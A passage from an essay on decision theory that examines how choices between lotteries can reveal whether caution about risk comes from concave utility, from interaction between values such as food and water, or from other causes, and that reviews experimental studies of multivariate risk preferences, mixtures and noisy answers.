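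Some writers deny that leaving expected utility leads to inconsistency. Hill (2020) argues that theorists have formalised consistency over time incorrectly and that a better version removes the conflict, though he is mainly concerned with unknown probabilities. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable. It cites updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. Such an agent would refuse the second trade because it had planned to. These replies may show that the agent can avoid a sure loss, but they don't give the hiker a reason to care about water that exists only if the coin lands the other way.

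The traveller doesn't need any of these replies. She would accept a sure city break worth 6 over the unknown trip, but she wouldn't be giving up something she was certain to prefer later. If she packs for skiing, she may well end up at the beach with the wrong clothes.

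## How can choices show which reason is at work?

When an agent takes a sure (5, 5) over the crossed lottery, an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9), we learn very little about why. If it maximises expected utility, the choice means only that

u(5, 5) > ½u(9, 1) + ½u(1, 9),

and many utility functions satisfy this. An agent with utility √x + √y refuses the lottery because it is cautious about each value. An agent with utility xy refuses because the values interact, and one with √(xy) has both reasons. We could keep lowering the sure offer until the agent is indifferent, but that wouldn't settle the matter either. Agents with utilities xy and log x + log y both stop at (3, 3), and only the first cares about the pairing.

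### Four tests

Four other kinds of choice can help. One is the single-value test, in which we fix y at 5 and offer the agent a choice between 5 units of x and an even chance of 1 or 9. This isolates the agent's attitude to gambles over x alone. The test is worth repeating at other levels of y, because some agents, such as the one with utility min(x, y), refuse the gamble only at some of them.

In the blend test, we find two bundles that the agent considers equally good, then ask it to choose between their blend and an even chance of either one. The test isolates an expected-utility agent's tastes, so we could learn as much by offering it a choice between (5, 5) and (9, 1) without a lottery. The test can't show whether the agent cares about pairing.

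To tell which reason is at work, we need the re-pairing test, a choice between the crossed lottery and the aligned one, which gives an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1). An agent with additive utility is indifferent between them. Peter and Rey (2022) point out in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking* that someone's attitudes to gambles over each value separately do not affect how we classify them on this test. A person can be cautious about both wealth and health and still want to be rich in the same circumstances in which they are healthy, a combination economists often assume.

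Finally, in the mixture test, we ask the agent to choose between the lottery and each of its parts. An expected-utility agent never ranks a lottery above both parts or below both. If an agent consistently does either, neither concave utility nor interaction can explain it, and we should look for another explanation, such as a need to plan.

The table gives the answers of several agents. The agents in the last three rows don't maximise expected utility. One follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², and the other two average each value before applying their formula.

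| Agent | Single-value test | Blend test | Re-pairing test | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | All equal |
| √x + √y | Sure amount | (5, 5) | Indifferent | All equal |
| xy | Indifferent | (5, 5) | Aligned | All equal |
| √(xy) | Sure amount | (5, 5) | Aligned | All equal |
| √(x + y) | Sure amount | Indifferent | Crossed | All equal |
| x + y, with r(p) = p² | Sure amount | Indifferent | Crossed | All equal |
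| xy, averaging first | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Lottery beats both parts |
| max(x, y), averaging first | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Both parts beat the lottery |

The agent with utility √(x + y) and the one that follows Buchak's theory give the same answers throughout. To tell them apart, one part of the mixture test must itself be a lottery. Suppose a coin decides between 25 units of x and an even chance of 0 or 100 units of x, with no y in either case. Only the agent that follows Buchak's theory finds this mixture worse than both of its parts.

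### Caution about money

Most experiments on risk aversion use only money, which makes them single-value tests. The best known is the Holt–Laury task, a list of ten choices between two lotteries. The "safe" lottery pays $16 or $21, and the "risky" one pays $1 or $38.50. The chance of the better prize is the same in both lotteries and rises from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safe lottery four times and then switches, so experimenters usually interpret five or more safe choices as risk aversion.

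Goeree and García-Pola (2024), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, argue that this reading is a mistake. It relies on a family of utility functions that are either concave everywhere or convex everywhere, and people may not have such functions. Suppose someone's utilities for $1, $16, $21 and $38.50 are 0, 0.6, 0.65 and 1, because $16 and $21 seem much the same to them. They will make six safe choices. But unlike any risk-averse person, they will also swap a sure $21 for a gamble with a 7/9 chance of $16 and a 2/9 chance of $38.50. The gamble has the same average payoff but a higher expected utility, about 0.69.

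Their own test uses such swaps. A mean-preserving spread moves some of a lottery's probability outwards, to a lower prize and a higher one, without changing the average. Each of the 72 subjects saw six lotteries over the same four prizes and made two choices about each. In one choice, they could replace every chance of $16 with a gamble between $1 and $21. In the other, they could replace every chance of $21 with the gamble just described. Someone with concave utility refuses both replacements.

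The subjects refused both spreads only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They accepted both 15 per cent of the time and exactly one in the remaining cases. Yet 69 per cent of them made at least five safe choices in the Holt–Laury task, and the number of safe choices did not correlate with how often they refused both spreads. So a researcher who used this standard task to judge whether someone rejected food and water out of caution could easily get the wrong answer, even before considering interaction.

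Answers to survey questions about risk tolerance are also not a clean measure of risk aversion, let alone of anything about several values. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, measured the risk attitudes of 658 adolescents, including prudence, which roughly means preferring to face an extra fair gamble when one is richer. They found that survey questions about risk tolerance often predict behaviour because the answers reflect prudence and related attitudes.

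### Wealth and years of life

In *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019) ran both the single-value test and the re-pairing test on the same 98 people. They asked the subjects to imagine having €240,000 and 40 years left to live, then offered them hypothetical gambles that changed one or both amounts. The subjects received course credits.

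In one question about wealth alone, subjects chose between an even chance of gaining €44,000 or €20,000 and an even chance of gaining both sums or neither. About 82 per cent chose the first gamble, which has the same average and less risk. The re-pairing questions had the same form. In one, subjects chose between an even chance of gaining €20,000 or nine more years of life and an even chance of gaining both or neither. The first option is the crossed lottery, and 74 per cent preferred it.

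Attema and colleagues asked three questions of each kind and classified people by their majority answer:

| Share of subjects | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk averse about wealth | 84% | 49% |
| Risk averse about years of life | 91% | 45% |
| Preferred the crossed pairing | 79% | 29% |

The choices about losses are especially informative. When only one value was at stake, the subjects split almost evenly, so the group seemed neither cautious nor reckless. But 71 per cent preferred an even chance of losing both money and years, or neither, to the certainty of losing one or the other. Nobody could have predicted this from the group's attitudes to each value alone. The attitudes are still related, since individuals who took risks with losses of one value were more likely to prefer having both losses together.

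For gains, most people treated money and years of life as substitutes, so the interaction was the opposite of that between food and water. For losses, the interaction reversed, which is hard to explain with a theory that gives each combination of wealth and lifespan a fixed utility. Such a theory could still fit, because all the gains lay above the starting point and all the losses below it, but the interaction would have to change direction exactly at the starting point the experimenters happened to use. It seems more likely that people were judging changes from that point.

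Choices about health can show the same pattern as choices about food and water. Attema and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people chose between two lotteries. The first gave an even chance of a long life without pain or a short life with pain. The second gave an even chance of a long life with pain or a short life without pain. People generally preferred the first, presumably because extra years are worth less to someone in constant pain.

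Ebert and Kuilen (2015) studied values other than health in *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*. They paired a person's wealth with waiting time in one experiment and with someone else's wealth in another. The second pairing resembles the LessWrong commenter's example of one's own happiness and everyone else's, and Ebert and Kuilen connect it with aversion to inequality. A preference about how two people's payoffs are combined may come from a dislike of unequal outcomes, so it needn't mean that money is more useful to someone whose neighbour is rich.

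### Money on two dates

The same amount of money on two dates can also count as two values. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, offered 256 students lotteries that paid either €5 or €10 on each of two dates, such as today and in four weeks. In the aligned version, the second payment equalled the first. In the crossed version, the second payment was the other amount. In the independent version, separate dice decided each payment. Students chose between each lottery and a list of sure sums paid immediately, and one randomly chosen decision was actually paid out.

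On average, the students valued the crossed version more than the aligned one, by 6 to 8 per cent of the value of the independent version. But 34 to 38 per cent of them were neutral, and 12 to 17 per cent preferred the aligned version. Rohde and Yu report that Andersen and colleagues (2018) and Ebert and van de Kuilen (2019) had also found a preference for the crossed version, but by asking people to compare the two directly, which may have drawn attention to the pairing.

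The design also allows a test of expected utility. Tossing a coin to choose between the crossed and aligned versions gives the same odds as the independent version, so an expected-utility agent must value the independent version between the other two, however the dates interact. By Rohde and Yu's classification, 22 students valued it above both and 26 valued it below both. Most students also had a different attitude to positive correlation (the aligned version compared with the independent one) than to negative correlation (the crossed version compared with the independent one). Rohde and Yu take this as evidence against expected utility.

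That conclusion may be too strong, because noisy answers would produce a similar pattern. A student who overvalues the independent version by mistake will seem to dislike both positive and negative correlation, and one who undervalues it will seem to like both. About as many students seemed to dislike both as seemed to like both, as we'd expect from mistakes, although Rohde and Yu tried to allow for these by requiring the same answer in at least two of three pairs of dates.

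The average preference for the crossed version also has more than one possible explanation. The crossed version always pays €15 in total, while the aligned version pays €10 or €20, so someone who is cautious about their total income will prefer the crossed version, as the agent with utility √(x + y) in the table does. Rohde and Yu also show that someone who values each date separately, but gives extra weight to bad outcomes as in Buchak's theory, can have the same preference. The experiment shows that many people care about the pairing, but not that having money today changes what money next month is good for.

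### Trading the prizes

Choices are harder to interpret if people can exchange one value for another after the lottery, because they will then judge each prize by what they can trade it for. For example, a student who gets €10 today and €5 next month can save some of the first payment.

Suppose the hiker knows that a trader will swap food for water, or water for food, one for one. If they take the coin flip between 1000 units of food and 1000 of water, they can trade half of whatever they win and have (500, 500), enough for 501 days. They should now choose the flip over a sure (100, 100), even if the trader wants four units for every one, because they can still end up with (200, 200) and live for 200.4 days. The hiker's tastes haven't changed, but a researcher couldn't detect them from this choice.

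With one-for-one trade, only the total w = x + y matters. The product agent always trades until it has equal amounts, so a total of w gives it a utility of w²/4. The crossed lottery and (5, 5) both have a total of 10, and the agent becomes indifferent between them. It also starts to like gambles over x alone. With y at 5, an even chance of 1 or 9 units of x gives a total of 6 or 14, for an average utility of 29, while 5 units for certain give 25. Here is what trade does to three of the agents from the first table:

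| Utility | Utility of a total w | Single-value test | Blend test | Re-pairing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | w²/4 | Gamble | Indifferent | Aligned |
| √(xy) | w/2 | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| √x + √y | √(2w) | Sure amount | Indifferent | Crossed |

The agent with utility √(xy) now looks exactly like one that adds the values. The agent with √x + √y appears to have an interaction, though it has none. The product agent, which was neutral about gambles over x, now appears to enjoy gambling with its wealth. If x costs twice as much as y, the product agent will even choose the crossed lottery over (5, 5), since the two prizes are then worth 19 and 11 and the blend is worth 15.

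A researcher who wants to observe interaction needs prizes that people can't easily exchange, such as a meal and a drink that they must have on the spot. Years of life are a reasonable choice, although money can buy some health care. Prizes that people can resell are a poor choice, and payments on two dates are only slightly better, because most students can move €5 from one month to the next.

### Mistakes and indecision

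All four tests assume that people would give the same answer if we asked again. Attema and colleagues repeated some of their questions, and subjects gave the same answer 77 per cent of the time. If every answer has the same independent chance of being a slip, that chance is about 13 per cent, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77.

A slip rate of this size can make consistent people look inconsistent. Goeree and García-Pola found that only two of their 72 subjects made the same pair of choices for all six lotteries, as expected utility requires. But someone who obeyed the theory and slipped 13 per cent of the time would make all twelve decisions without a slip only 19 per cent of the time. In a group of 72 such people, we'd expect about 14 to do so. The actual number was far lower, so slips probably aren't the whole explanation, though people may well have slipped more often when the options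 had equal averages.

Slips matter even more in the mixture test. Suppose someone prefers A to B and, as expected utility requires, ranks a coin flip between them in the middle. A slip in the choice between A and the flip makes them seem to prefer the flip to both A and B, while a slip in the choice between B and the flip makes them seem to prefer both A and B to the flip. With a 13 per cent slip rate, one of these patterns appears about 23 per cent of the time. Someone who answers at random produces one of them half the time, with both patterns equally likely.

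*An Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of Decision-Making Under Risk* (Lucia, 2024) reports a test of this kind that Lucia ran online with Shunto Kobayashi on 500 people. In one version, A was a sure $15 and B was an even chance of $30 or nothing. Subjects chose between A and a 50-50 mixture of the two, and separately between B and the mixture. Across 25 such pairs, subjects broke the rule in over 47 per cent of their answers. They favoured the mixture in about 55 per cent of those cases and avoided it in the rest. Coombs and Huang found similar figures in 1976.

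These figures are close to what random answers would produce. But random answers wouldn't produce the correlation of 0.63, across the 25 pairs, between how often subjects favoured the mixture and how often they showed Allais's pattern of being more cautious when one option was certain. In another experiment, Lucia asked people how confident they were in each choice, and found that confident and quick choices were more likely to satisfy independence. Many violations may therefore come from people who haven't made up their minds.

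### Do people want the mixture?

*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) reviews experiments that let people build a mixture themselves or answer the same question repeatedly. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) found that 71 per cent of participants changed their answer at least once when the same question came up several times in a row. In an experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), 94 per cent showed some preference for mixing. These results may not show that people enjoy leaving things to chance. Rehbeck and Stelnicki (2024) also let people mix two sums of money, where the larger sum is plainly better, and over 70 per cent of the mixtures still gave some chance to the smaller one.

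Adeney's own experiment tests whether people want the mixtures they make. In the main version, participants saw two lotteries over money and used a slider to set the chance of getting each, in steps of 10 percentage points. In about half the answers, they mixed the lotteries by giving both some chance. Later, participants saw a mixture they had made next to one of the original lotteries and used the slider again. Someone who had made the mixture because they liked it best should now give it a 100% chance.

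Participants put at least nine-tenths of the weight on their own mixture in under 15 per cent of these cases, less than the 18 per cent that random settings would produce. In 76 per cent of cases the two settings pointed the same way. For example, someone who had given lottery A most of the weight against B also gave A most of the weight against the mixture. Adeney concludes that the mixtures mostly reflect a preference for one lottery, plus noise.

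The evidence against deliberate mixing is stronger than the evidence for noise. Random settings would point the same way 60 per cent of the time, or 68 per cent if we take the first settings as given, so the observed 76 per cent is only modestly higher than chance. Some people may also have failed to recognise their own mixtures. When Adeney told another group that one option in each pair was a lottery they had specified earlier or that the computer had chosen for them, the share choosing the mixture rose to 24 per cent. In a third group, which made repeated choices instead of using a slider, the share was 11 per cent. Adeney excluded 224 of the 900 people recruited for the study, mostly for failing comprehension questions.

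Sliders and repeated questions can reveal a liking for mixtures but not a dislike of them, because someone who dislikes the mixture puts all the weight on one lottery, just as an expected-utility agent would. Lucia's pairs of choices can reveal both. Neither experiment can detect interaction between values, because every prize was a sum of money. For food and water, the experiments are useful mainly as a warning that someone who ranks a lottery and its parts oddly may not give the same ranking when asked again.

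### Beliefs about the odds

People may also doubt the odds they are given. Suppose someone's utility is x + y, so they have neither reason to refuse a lottery, but they suspect that the worse side of the coin comes up 60 per cent of the time. In the single-value test, they expect the gamble to give 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2 units of x, so they take the sure 5. In the re-pairing test, they value the aligned lottery at 8.4 and the crossed one at 10, so they choose the crossed one. We would wrongly conclude that they were cautious about x and disliked having high amounts of x and y together.

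The blend test is less vulnerable to this problem, because the product agent prefers (5, 5) to both (9, 1) and (1, 9) and so refuses the lottery whatever it believes about the coin. For the other tests, we can offer the gamble a second time with the sides of the coin swapped. A person who suspects a particular side, but isn't cautious, will then accept, while a sufficiently cautious person will refuse both times. This doesn't help with someone who expects to lose whichever side they are given.

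Outside an experiment, we often have to guess both a person's beliefs and their attitude to risk. *Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility* (Chambers and Gerasimou, 2024) shows that some choices reveal little about that attitude even when we know the beliefs. Suppose someone has $5 to divide between a ticket that pays if a coin lands heads and an equally priced ticket that pays if it lands tails, and thinks heads has a 70 per cent chance. If they put everything on heads, they might be risk neutral or enjoy risk, but they might also be risk averse with utility log(10 + x), because this function is not steep enough near zero to make a dollar on tails worthwhile.

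Chambers and Gerasimou prove that if a finite set of all-or-nothing choices fits some strictly risk-averse expected-utility agent that gives every outcome some chance, it also fits risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents with the same beliefs. Such choices are common. In one experiment they cite, 45 per cent of 207 subjects made at least one. We would learn more from an agent that divided its money between the tickets, because a risk-seeking expected-utility agent never does this, and a risk-neutral one has no reason to unless the prices happen to match its beliefs.
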